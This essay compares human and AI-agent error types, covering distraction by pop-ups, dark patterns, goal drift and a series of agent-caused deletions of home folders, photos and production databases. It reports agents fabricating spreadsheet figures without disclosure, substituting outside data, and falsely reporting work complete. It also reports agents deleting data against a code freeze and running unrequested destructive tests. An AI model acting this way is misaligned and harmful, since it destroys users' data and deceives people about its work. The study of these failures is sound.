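Another comparison suggests that slips make up a larger share of people's errors than of agents'. AgentNet, a dataset for training agents, contains 22,532 recordings of people demonstrating desktop tasks. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors, such as wrong clicks, account for 84.3% of the errors in these recordings. In their own study of agents, the figure was 19.1%.

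If the two figures were comparable, they would mean that people mostly slip and agents mostly make mistakes. Hu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but use the figures to argue that existing training data contain too few of the errors agents make.

These numbers alone are not good enough grounds for that conclusion. AgentNet recordings average 18.8 steps, and only 7.2% involve more than one application. The agents' runs in Hu and colleagues' study were about three times as long, and most involved several applications. An early wrong decision has less time to cause trouble in a short task. People recording demonstrations also tend to know how to do the task, so they are less likely to plan it badly.

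A third dataset makes the human explanation look even weaker. GUI-Reflection contains very short tasks on mobile devices, with errors that researchers inserted artificially. Hu and colleagues estimate that 71.2% of these are execution errors, which is almost as high a share as in AgentNet, even though no person made them by accident. Task length and the way researchers collect errors may explain much of the contrast with agents.

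In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and several agents working on the same project. In three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, one scientist directed a team of Claude agents that operated an X-ray instrument, analysed the measurements and chose where to measure next. Luthra and colleagues kept all the messages, then used models to search them for corrections and trace each corrected error to whoever had introduced it.

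The search found 392 corrections. The scientist had introduced 21 of the errors and the agents 335, and the other 36 had no identifiable source. According to Luthra and colleagues, the scientist's errors were mostly slips, misreadings of the experiment's status and inaccurate estimates. The scientist gave the wrong data folder, entered a value that was off by a factor of ten, and said the team had collected no data when files were already on the disk. The scientist also gave a sample-to-detector distance that a calibration measurement showed to be inaccurate.

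Only some of the errors in this small sample are slips in Reason's sense. The wrong value could be a typing slip, but someone who believes there are no data and says so has done what they intended. That error is a mistake, and so is a poor estimate.

Many of the agents' errors were false statements about the experiment, such as a wrong diagnosis or a misread result. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements to be at least 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that this was the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but a fault in the program that chose the positions kept it from having any effect. The lead agent had treated the setting as proof of what the instrument was doing. People make the same kind of mistake when they set an alarm and forget that the phone is on silent.

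Whether the scientist or the agents were more reliable depends on whether errors are counted per message or per token. The scientist wrote 17% of the messages and introduced only 6% of the errors with a known source, so the agents made about three times as many errors per message. But the scientist's messages were short, totaling about 18,000 tokens, while the agents' totaled about 6.6 million. The scientist made one error for roughly every 860 tokens, compared with one for roughly every 20,000 for the agents.

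Neither figure is a fair error rate, because the scientist and the agents did different jobs. The scientist gave instructions and judged results, while the agents wrote code and ran the instrument. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. It covers a single scientist at a single instrument, so it is very weak evidence about people in general. The tracing seems fairly sound, though. Two models from another developer checked every chain from error to correction, and one confirmed 84% of them and the other 79%.

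### The same steps with different tools

People and agents may do the same assignment so differently that they have different opportunities for error. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired freelancers with relevant experience to do 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three people and four agents did each task, which produced 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

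People and agents shared 83.0% of their high-level steps and nearly always took them in the same order. But within each step, people mostly used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code, even for design work. A task took a person 981 actions on average and an agent 34, although a single agent action could type an entire file.

The way a task is done affects which errors are likely. Someone who copies 200 figures into a spreadsheet by hand has 200 chances to mistype one, and will probably get most of them right. An agent that copies them with a script can't mistype individual figures, but if the script reads the wrong column, all 200 are wrong. If that counts as one error, a person who mistypes two figures gets a worse score than the agent, even though the agent's spreadsheet is useless.

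The people also often reread the instructions in the middle of long tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may make up for people's limited memory or help them clarify the next step. Either way, rereading is a sensible protection against lapses. The agents didn't do this, although an agent planning its next step can overlook an instruction that is still in its context.

The most worrying difference was what agents did when they were stuck. One task was to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which was easy for people. An agent that couldn't read the images entered plausible made-up numbers and didn't mention this in its written reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched for reports online and used those instead. These happened to be public documents, but the same approach with a company's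 private accounts could fill a report with another company's figures. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage fabrication by rewarding an agent for producing an output without checking how it got there.

The comparison is limited because it covers few tasks and the models are now old. Wang and colleagues also describe the agents' failures in more detail than the people's. Much of what they say about the people concerns work that went beyond the instructions, such as designing a web page for phones as well as laptops. Their examples can't show how often people cut corners. Even so, newer models also fabricate, as when GPT 5.5 summarized a document it hadn't opened.

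### Do agents' mistakes cluster, and do they come with a warning?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that AI systems make mistakes in a different pattern from people. Human mistakes tend to cluster where a person's knowledge runs out, and the person often knows it. A bookkeeper who gets one foreign tax form wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, and may well admit to being unsure about foreign tax. A manager can then check those forms and worry less about the payroll. According to Schneier and Sanders, AI mistakes don't cluster like this, and others can't use them to recognise what the AI doesn't know. If they are right, a manager can't tell which of an agent's tasks need checking.

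The results from OS-Omni count against the first part of this argument, at least for computer use. Agents' failures cluster strongly by platform. Opus 5.5 failed seven of 48 tasks on Linux and 28 of 48 on iOS, while Gemini 4 Argon failed two on Linux and 39 on iOS. iOS and macOS are the two worst platforms for all three leading agents, so a company that used any of them could reasonably check the agent's work on Apple devices more closely.

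People's failures hardly cluster by platform in these results, but the results are averaged over participants. Someone who has used only an iPhone may have trouble with every Android task, and an Android user may have trouble with every iPhone task, but neither pattern would show up in the average. The benchmark therefore can't show that agents' failures cluster more than an individual person's.

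Schneier and Sanders were also writing about AI mistakes in general, and errors that cluster by platform could still be more random within each platform. An agent that can fill in every form on a travel site may still book the same trip twice. Researchers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out whether such errors recur in the same places.

Their point about ignorance is better supported. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, people said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation for it, and they accepted a false belief 15 times, or about five admissions for every false belief. The agents admitted to not understanding a rule 29 times and accepted 593 false beliefs, or about one admission for every 20 false beliefs. The agents wrote everything down, which inflates their number of false beliefs but should also have made their admissions easier to find.

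The agents weren't always overconfident, however. They recorded 83 occasions on which they hadn't yet worked out a level's goal, which is more per game than the 57 among people. But they seldom reported having no idea what the goal was. They had at least one guess on 79 of those occasions, while people had one on 36 of their 57.

The agent that made up figures for the bills gave no warning. A bookkeeper who couldn't read a receipt might leave the cell blank, which would show a manager where to look. The agent filled in every cell, so the made-up figures looked just like any it might have read correctly.

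Managers often judge where someone will go wrong by asking what they would find difficult themselves. This would not have worked for the agents in OS-Omni. People failed roughly a quarter of the tasks on Linux and a similar share on iOS, while Gemini 4 Argon failed 4% on Linux and 81% on iOS. Schneier and Sanders are also right in this respect, even though the errors cluster by platform.

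## Is off-task behaviour a kind of distraction?

People call an agent "distracted" when it does any of four different things. It may respond to something on the screen unrelated to the task. It may lose sight of its goal over a long run, or repeat a step it has already finished. It may also start a side task that nobody gave it and nothing on the screen suggested.

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated an accidental click that opened the Help menu while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, was creating a Python file. The model turned to the menu and left the file unfinished.

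A stock-trading simulation provides an example of a lost goal. In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told agents to reduce the carbon emissions of an investment portfolio, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. After 16 rounds of pursuing profit, GPT-4o mini strayed far from the emissions goal it was supposed to return to.

An agent in OS-Omni submitted the same bank transfer twice, repeating a step it had already finished. This differs from clicking a dead button 27 times, because the first transfer had worked.

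The best-known possible example of an agent choosing its own side task is still Claude's visit to photos of Yellowstone in 2024, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether something on the screen prompted it.

### How the screen can change the next action

A model chooses its next action based on the user's instruction, its own earlier text and the screenshots together. Developers train models to give instructions more weight than other content, but no separate part of the system stores the goal and protects it from other input. Anything visible in a screenshot can therefore affect what the agent does next.

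Suppose the agent archiving last year's invoices receives a screenshot with a banner offering more storage. The banner may cover the Archive button, and it adds two other buttons, "Upgrade" and "Not now". The agent has to recognise that the banner isn't part of the task and then return to the invoices. *Caution for the Environment* (2024), an early study of irrelevant pop-ups, recommendations and chat messages, distinguishes two kinds of failure. An agent can misperceive the screen, or it can perceive it well and still choose an action that suits the distraction better than the goal. Prompting models to reason step by step helped them interpret the screen but also made them more distracted. Distraction may have increased because whatever a model writes about a pop-up becomes part of its input.

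Agents also have trouble working out why the screen has changed. A person whose window suddenly closes usually knows whether they closed it, but Sun and colleagues found that agents often attributed changes to their own last action when something else had caused them.

An agent's record of its own actions can also mislead it. In a test reported in *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o typed a search term into an app, which then crashed. It reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its history showed that it had entered the term, but the box now contained a recommended search. This is the reverse of the duplicate transfer, because the agent skipped a step that it needed to repeat. Both errors can arise when an agent's record of its actions no longer matches the state of the computer.

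### Which disturbances do the most harm?

For AgentHijack, Sun and colleagues added nine ordinary disturbances, one at a time, to the 369 tasks in OSWorld. The agents could take at most 15 actions per task. The following results are for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which did best of the nine existing models when there were no disturbances.

| Disturbance | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Decorative marks on the screen | 23.3% |
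| Subtitles across the screen | 22.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% |
| Lost network connection | 22.0% |
| Minimised window | 20.8% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% |
| Request to log in | 10.5% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% |

The marks and subtitles are the purest distractions on the list because they are visible but irrelevant to the task. They made almost no difference. The large drops in performance came from disturbances that covered the screen, changed its layout or stopped the agent from continuing. A request for a password that the agent doesn't have isn't really a distraction, and a change of resolution mainly affects how accurately the agent clicks.

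Errors involving pop-ups are harder to classify. Closing a pop-up uses up one of the agent's few actions, and a pop-up can hide the button the agent needs. But agents also clicked on pop-ups when the right button was in full view, which looks like distraction.

The accidental click reduced this model's success rate by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The larger UI-TARS-72B-DPO fell from 22.4% to 14.4% under the same disturbance, so following a stray menu may be a serious problem for some models but not others. All of these models fail most of the tasks even without a disturbance, which limits what we can conclude about stronger agents.

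Chen and colleagues used battery warnings, permission requests, network problems and crashes to interrupt 152 tasks in Android apps. All five models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.3% to 68.4%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained specifically for phone screens, fell from 59.9% to 27.0%.

When an update prompt offered both "Install Now" and "Close", the agents usually closed it and carried on. Chen and colleagues then removed the "Close" button, so an agent had to go through the installation and find its way back to the task. Of the tasks it could do without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96.2% when the prompts had two buttons, but only 41.3% when they had one. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the figures were 82.4% and 9.3%. The agents dismissed interruptions easily but had trouble taking a detour and then resuming the task, although a longer route also offers more chances to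 fail for other reasons.

Stronger models have the same weakness in a milder form. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten specially built websites. The models passed about 54% of the checkpoints that marked progress through a task when pages were undisturbed, and 43% when there were pop-ups. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in both conditions, though pop-ups raised their average number of steps from 7.0 to 9.7. These models are no longer the best available, and the students were probably more comfortable with awkward websites than most people are.

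### Designs that mislead people too

Dark patterns are on-screen designs meant to mislead people, such as a pre-ticked box for premium delivery or a false claim that an item is nearly sold out. They allow a fairly direct comparison between people and agents, because both can encounter the same design on the same page.

For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 web tasks, each with a misleading design, and collected another 100 from real websites. On the built pages, the designs worked on people 31.0% of the time and on the six agents between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time. On the real pages, they worked on people 33.4% of the time and on agents between 55.0% and 71.4%. On copies of the built pages without the misleading designs, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the designs caused the failures.

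Two other studies found a smaller difference between people and agents. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted misleading designs into 55 live websites and tested 29 people and five agents on them. Both groups avoided preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more obvious pressure, such as fake testimonials and attempts to shame the user, more than 85% of the time.

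The studies disagree most about false signs of popularity, such as made-up reviews. In DECEPTICON, these worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents 60.0% to 94.1% of the time. In SusBench, agents mostly resisted them. So did all six agents in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 designs with only one task for each. The studies also used different pages, tasks and agents, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement. Together, the studies don't support a general claim that agents are easier to mislead than people.

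Tang and colleagues also looked at why people and agents fell for the designs. Their 22 human participants often skimmed the page for anything that stood out, or agreed to register because other websites also require it. The agents' written reasoning suggested different reasons. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to touch it. When a website secretly added an extra item to the cart, 70% of the people who did that task on their own noticed and corrected it. Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate but went to the checkout anyway.

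An agent can take its task so narrowly that it ignores something the user would obviously have wanted it to fix. This lets the user down, but it isn't distraction, because the agent stayed on the task.

### Losing the goal over a long run

Goal drift doesn't need a pop-up or a misleading button. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with newer models and measured drift at each step:

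drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) ÷ total budget

A drift score of 0 means all the money is in the right stocks, and 1 means it is all in the wrong ones. An agent that puts $70 million of its $100 million into the right stocks and $30 million into the wrong ones has a drift score of 0.3.

The agents had to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders and news reports pushed them to prioritise emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted from the profit goal, but the newer models hardly drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal.

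The original goal stayed in the agents' instructions throughout, so this wasn't a lapse like those caused by a program deleting old screenshots. At least some agents understood the goal. In a version where the goal changed partway through, many put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Unclear instructions were part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt said explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

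Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift because the goal gets too far back in the input. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, a single repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies the history contained, the worse the agent did afterwards. This suggests that agents drift partly because they continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

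These agents traded through software commands and didn't have to read a screen. Their environment also pushed them towards a competing goal, which rarely happens in spreadsheet work. Still, an agent at a computer builds up the same kind of history and could continue an outdated pattern in the same way.

A long run can also go wrong without a rival goal. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Failures typically began when an agent misjudged its situation, for instance by wrongly believing that an order had already arrived. The agent then got caught up in side issues or abandoned the business altogether, which might look from the outside like losing interest.

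### Habit, fatigue and boredom

Habit, the source of Norman's capture errors, is the best-supported part of the human account. Conventions that a model learned in training could have a similar effect. In StressWeb, Bai and colleagues tested this by making certain buttons respond only to a double click. The models' average score fell from about 54% to 26%, a much larger drop than pop-ups caused. GPT-5.2 used an average of 96 of its 100 permitted steps, compared with 66 on the normal pages. The students still passed every checkpoint and needed less than one extra step on average.

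However, an agent that doesn't know about the new rule is making a mistake, not a capture error. A second version of the test is closer to Norman's idea, because a notice on the page explained the double click. The models did only slightly better, at 31%. The scores don't separate agents that overlooked the notice, which would be another mistake, from agents that wrote "double-click" in their plan and then clicked once, which would be a capture error.

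The drift experiments suggest that an agent's recent actions might also work like a habit. But a person builds a habit over weeks or years and takes it from one task to the next. A pattern in an agent's history forms within a single run and has no effect once the program clears that history.

There is much less evidence for fatigue. A tired person does worse as time passes, even if nothing else changes. In the filler-text test, a longer input caused little drift on its own. Backlund and Petersson found that breakdowns weren't directly related to the agent's memory filling up. *Drift No More?* (2025), a study of long conversations, found that drift levelled off and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Some long runs end in what *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls a "meltdown", in which an agent that was wrong but coherent starts repeating and contradicting itself. This may look like exhaustion,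 but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

The experiments on pop-ups and drift give no evidence that agents go off task because of boredom. People's minds often wander during monotonous work, without anything around them prompting it. The equivalent in an agent's log would be reasoning about an unrelated subject that appears nowhere in its input. A bored agent might also leave repetitive tasks more often than varied ones of the same length and difficulty. The experiments didn't test for either sign.

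There are also reasons to doubt that boredom is a useful comparison. A model does nothing between one request and the next, so a long wait doesn't affect it unless the program includes the elapsed time in the next request. And agents can keep up dull, pointless activity for far longer than most people would. EvoCUA-32B, for example, waited 96 times in a row, when a bored agent might have turned to something else.

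### Why did Claude look at photos of Yellowstone?

At least six explanations fit the Yellowstone episode. Each would leave different evidence in the full record of the run.

| Possible explanation | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| A picture, link or suggested search caught Claude's attention | The item is visible in a screenshot just before Claude follows it |
| A stray click opened the browser and Claude carried on from there | The reasoning names something in the code editor, but the next screenshot shows the browser |
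| Claude was looking for pictures to use in the program it was writing | The reasoning connects the search to the coding task |
| Claude no longer had the coding instruction | The instruction is missing from the input |
| Text left over from another demonstration mentioned Yellowstone | The name appears in the input before the search |
| Claude started a side task without any prompt | Nothing in the input points to Yellowstone, and the reasoning states a new aim |

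The experiments make some of these explanations more plausible than others. Agents in AgentHijack followed menus that opened by accident and clicked on pop-ups they could have ignored, whereas none of the studies described here clearly shows an agent starting an unrelated task without a prompt. But we can't tell what Claude did on that occasion from what other agents tend to do. The published record is a short description and a clip, which isn't enough to decide between the six.

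The press filled this gap with human explanations. In the Futurism article *Claude AI Gets Bored During Coding Demonstration*, Landymore joked that a human employee who did this would have "a terminal case of being bored on the job". He also wrote that Claude browsed the photos "inexplicably", which was more accurate than the headline. Anthropic had encouraged the human explanations by writing that Claude "took a break" from the demonstration.

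There is even less evidence for the joke about ADHD, which Windows Central repeated. Doctors diagnose ADHD from a lasting pattern of behaviour in different parts of a person's life, so one short clip wouldn't be enough to diagnose a human, let alone a language model.

These articles were light-hearted, but their boredom explanation would mislead anyone who wanted to prevent a repeat. It implies that the agent should get shorter or more interesting tasks, and there is no evidence that this would help. Reminding the agent of its goal has at least reduced drift in conversations, and closing unnecessary windows would remove some of the things that could take it off task.

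Landymore raised the more serious question of what would happen if an agent got sidetracked into someone's social media instead of a page of photos. An agent that ended up in a logged-in account could post in the user's name, whether a pop-up, a stray click or a lost instruction had taken it there.

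## Are accidental deletions slips?

An agent that stops to look at photos wastes some time, but one that deletes them can destroy years of somebody's pictures. Press reports usually call such deletions accidents. After one in August 2026, the agent wrote "Sorry, typo", which would make the deletion a slip if it were true. We can test a claim like this by asking three questions about the command that deleted the files.

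1. Was it the command the agent meant to issue? If it departs from the agent's plan, the error is a slip.
2. Was the belief behind it true? If the command fits the plan but the plan rests on something false, the error is a mistake.
3. Had the user told the agent not to do this? If so, the deletion is a violation, or a lapse if the instruction had dropped out of the agent's input.

A "belief" here is anything the agent's plan takes for granted, such as that a folder is empty.

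The third question needs a qualification, because an agent can break an instruction without any sign that it knew. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the 2025 invoices and keep those from 2026, and a folder labelled "2025" contains a few from 2026. An agent that deletes the whole folder, believing it holds only 2025 invoices, breaks the instruction. Such an action is a mistake if it wouldn't have broken the instruction had the agent's belief been true, and deleting a folder of only 2025 invoices wouldn't have.

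Ideally, we would use the agent's log to judge whether a deletion was a slip. For most of the cases below, the public has only a command, a description of the damage and whatever the agent wrote afterwards, so the verdicts are provisional.

### When a name points to the wrong folder

These cases often involve `rm -rf`, a command on Unix-style systems that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the trash.

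The best candidate for a pure slip comes from December 2025, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. After reading the log, Claude wrote that the command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (quoted in Willison, 2025). The first three items look like ordinary project folders, but the fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home folder.

Programmers can do the same with a single keystroke. Someone who wants to delete a folder called `old` might type `rm -rf ~/ old` instead of `rm -rf ~/old`, and the extra space makes the command delete the home folder first.

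Claude called the extra item accidental, but the quoted command alone doesn't show whether it was a slip. Faulty programs sometimes create a folder actually named `~`. If this project contained one and the agent was trying to remove it, the agent issued the command it intended but was wrong about what `~` stood for.

A case from August 2026 is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* that the developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete it when the agent finished. Fable started a second copy of itself to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8.

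Opus 4.8 then tested whether the safeguards would stop the script from deleting important folders. The steps were probably something like this, though the variable name is invented:

1. The test stores the location of the home folder in a variable called `target`.
2. It checks whether the safeguard would let the script delete `target`. The safeguard correctly identifies the folder as dangerous, so the test passes.
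3. The cleanup step deletes `target`. This should be a leftover test folder, but the variable still holds the location of the home folder.

Guillemot stopped the process too late to save his 700 GB of data, and the files in `/tmp` that had annoyed him were still there. He later recovered most of the data.

The agent planned to delete a test folder but deleted the home folder instead. Its command was to delete whatever `target` contained, and the computer did so. Although the error resembles a slip, it can be read as a mistake because the agent was wrong about the variable's contents. The case is close to Norman's description error, except that the ambiguous description was in the code, where anyone could read it. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have noticed the clash of names because it is better at coding than Opus 4.8. That is plausible, but there is no report of both models attempting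 the same job.

OpenAI found a related confusion in its coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the most common pattern in "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The variable `$HOME` stores the location of the user's home folder. The model tries to change this variable to point to a temporary folder, then deletes the real home folder, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

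He didn't explain how the two folders get mixed up. The change to `$HOME` may apply only to the command that makes it. If the agent's next command starts afresh, `$HOME` again means the user's real home folder, and an agent that still takes it for the temporary folder will delete the wrong one. That would be a mistake in the technical sense too. A programmer with two terminal windows open can make the same error by changing the variable in one and cleaning up in the other.

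### False beliefs about the computer

The agent behind "Sorry, typo" was running Claude Opus 5 on a Windows computer, and its user had asked it to back up the system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* offers a likely explanation for the deletion. Windows writes the location of users' folders as `C:\Users\`, but the agent was using a Unix-style command line, which writes it as `/c/Users/`. The agent expected the first form, mistook the second for a backup in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` on the user's real folder. The user wrote that the agent had wiped the "entire drive", though the command covered only that user's profile.

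If this explanation is right, "typo" is the wrong word. A typo produces a command that differs from the plan, but here the agent concluded that a folder was a misplaced backup and then deleted that folder. The user also said, however, that the agent had put the backup in the wrong place. If the agent instead meant to delete that backup and left off the end of its path, the command would have deleted the folder above it, and the error would have been a slip.

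The case of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, leaves less room for doubt. In July 2025, a user who was trying it out asked it to rename the folder he was working in and move the files into a new subfolder. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, went through the transcript and set out what happened:

1. The agent tried to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
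2. It moved the files, one by one, to a folder that didn't exist, and each move destroyed a file.
3. It listed the contents of the original folder, found no files there and reported that this stage was complete.

Moving files one at a time to a folder that doesn't exist can destroy them. On many systems, the command renames the first file to the folder's name. Each later file then gets the same name and overwrites the one before it. With ten files, only the last would survive, under the wrong name. This would explain the loss, though Vanlightly doesn't spell out the mechanism.

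The agent meant to issue every move command, and each would have been correct if the new folder had existed. The error is therefore a mistake by the second question and a mode error in Norman's terms. The check in the third step couldn't reveal the problem, because the original folder would be empty whether the files had arrived or vanished. Looking in the new folder would have revealed it.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, made a similar mistake with a family's photographs in February 2026. Nick Davidov, an investor, asked it to organise his wife's desktop. It asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. The agent then deleted a folder of the photos she had taken over 15 years. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, Davidov said the agent had been trying to rename something.

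Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* describes a screenshot of Claude's account. Claude said its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be "a separate empty folder", but was the existing "photos" folder. Neither article explains the mix-up, but capitalization may have caused it. On a Mac, "Photos" and "photos" normally refer to the same folder. A script renaming "Photos" to "photos" may find that "photos" already exists, treat it as a second folder and delete it to make room.

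Both the agent's false belief and its choice of command contributed to the loss of the photos. The command `rmdir` removes a folder only if it is empty. It would have been enough for what the agent planned, and the photos would have survived the error. An agent that uses `rm -rf` when the weaker command would do may be following a pattern that is very common in its training data, much as people follow a habit, but the published text gives no reason for the choice.

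Davidov hadn't told the agent to leave the photos alone, so deleting them wasn't a violation in the usual sense. But he had only given it permission to delete temporary Office files. If the agent treated that as permission to delete files in general, it misunderstood what he had agreed to. We can't tell from the reports whether it did that or never connected his permission with the deletion of the photos.

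### How 614 links led to 48,218 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer lost most of a project to a cleanup script that Claude Code had written. He had asked for a series of repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went smoothly.

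The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The project had a script for this, `build_mirror.py`, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the script couldn't refresh the existing mirror in place. So the agent wrote its own script to remove the old mirror first.

The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to folders elsewhere. The junctions here led back to the live project.

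Suppose that the live project has a folder called `prices` and the mirror has a junction of the same name that leads to it. A file in that folder now has two addresses:

- `live\prices\2019.csv`
- `mirror\prices\2019.csv`

There is still only one file. If a script going through the mirror deletes it at the second address, it is gone from the live project as well. Checking that every address begins with `mirror` wouldn't prevent this, because the second address begins that way too.

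The agent's script included a safeguard against following links, but accounts differ on why it failed. The Czech article *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, on volny.centrum.cz, says the safeguard was meant to stop the script at symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link, so the script followed it. TechRadar reports instead that the script protected the folders at the level of the junctions but not the folders nested inside them. Both versions describe a programmer's mistake, in which the code works as written but doesn't cover the cases its author thinks it does.

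The script ran for 103 seconds and removed 55,550 files:

- 55,550 − 7,332 = 48,218 live files that it should not have touched
- 48,218 ÷ 55,550 = about 87% of everything it deleted
- 48,218 ÷ 614 = about 79 live files for each junction, on average
- 55,550 ÷ 103 = about 539 files per second

At that speed, a person who noticed the problem and took ten seconds to stop the script would have lost nearly 5,400 more files.

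The script also deleted part of the project's repository in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files so that developers can go back to them. It deleted the stored contents and the history but left the index, a list of 7,221 file paths. Git could therefore no longer restore thousands of the files on that list.

On the first question, the agent ran the script it meant to run. On the second, it relied on a false belief about its safeguard, either that it recognised junctions or that it covered everything beneath them. The qualification matters for the third question. The agent deleted 48,218 originals after the developer had told it to leave them alone. But if the safeguard had worked as the agent assumed, clearing the mirror would have left every original in place. The agent broke the instruction because of its mistake, so calling the deletion disobedience would be misleading.

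This account comes only from one Reddit post, which is no longer online, and the reports based on it. It is a little more credible because its numbers are consistent and the developer admitted a mistake of his own, not using GitHub properly.

### Deleting a database during a code freeze

The Replit case is different because the instruction prohibited exactly what the agent did. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent, which builds software from a user's descriptions. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

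It isn't clear what the agent assumed when it issued the command. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one real users depend on. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. The agent may therefore have treated the production database as a test database, where wiping data is routine.

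Even if that was so, the freeze still applied. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes at all, so deleting a test database would also have broken his instruction. A false belief could explain why the loss was so large, but not why the agent made a change during the freeze.

Of these cases, only this one fits the description of a violation reasonably well. It could still have been a lapse if the instruction dropped out of the agent's input during a long session, but Lemkin repeated the instruction, which makes this less likely. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists the intent as "unintentional", which is compatible with a violation because, as Reason pointed out, people who break rules usually intend the breach and not the harm.

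In a later case, reported in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for. Such tests are normal on a database that exists only for testing. Vaughan mentions no order against them, so the agent seems to have confused the two kinds of database while doing a side task it had started on its own. If Lemos had announced a freeze, the same command would have been a violation.

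### A case with too little evidence

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus were gone. He restored them from Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* gives neither the command nor the version of Claude.

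Changing page numbers doesn't require deleting anything, which makes this a strange error. In a message to Baude quoted in NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, Claude referred to "all top-level Class N 2023 notes", which suggests that the deletion removed the files in one folder but not its subfolders. Claude also said that the page check had found one wrong citation and that it hadn't yet edited the notes.

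That would fit an agent that made temporary copies for the check and then cleaned up in the wrong folder. The deletion was a slip if the agent mistyped the folder name, but a mistake if it took the originals for its own copies. The clue also fits very different explanations, and we can't tell which is right without the command.

| Case | Command as planned? | Belief true? | Against an instruction? | Closest type |
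|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home folder in a list of deletions (December 2025) | Probably not | Unclear | None reported | Slip |
| 700 GB home directory | In wording, yes | No | None reported | Mistake, with features of a slip |
| "Sorry, typo" | Probably | No | None reported | Mistake |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | None reported | Mistake |
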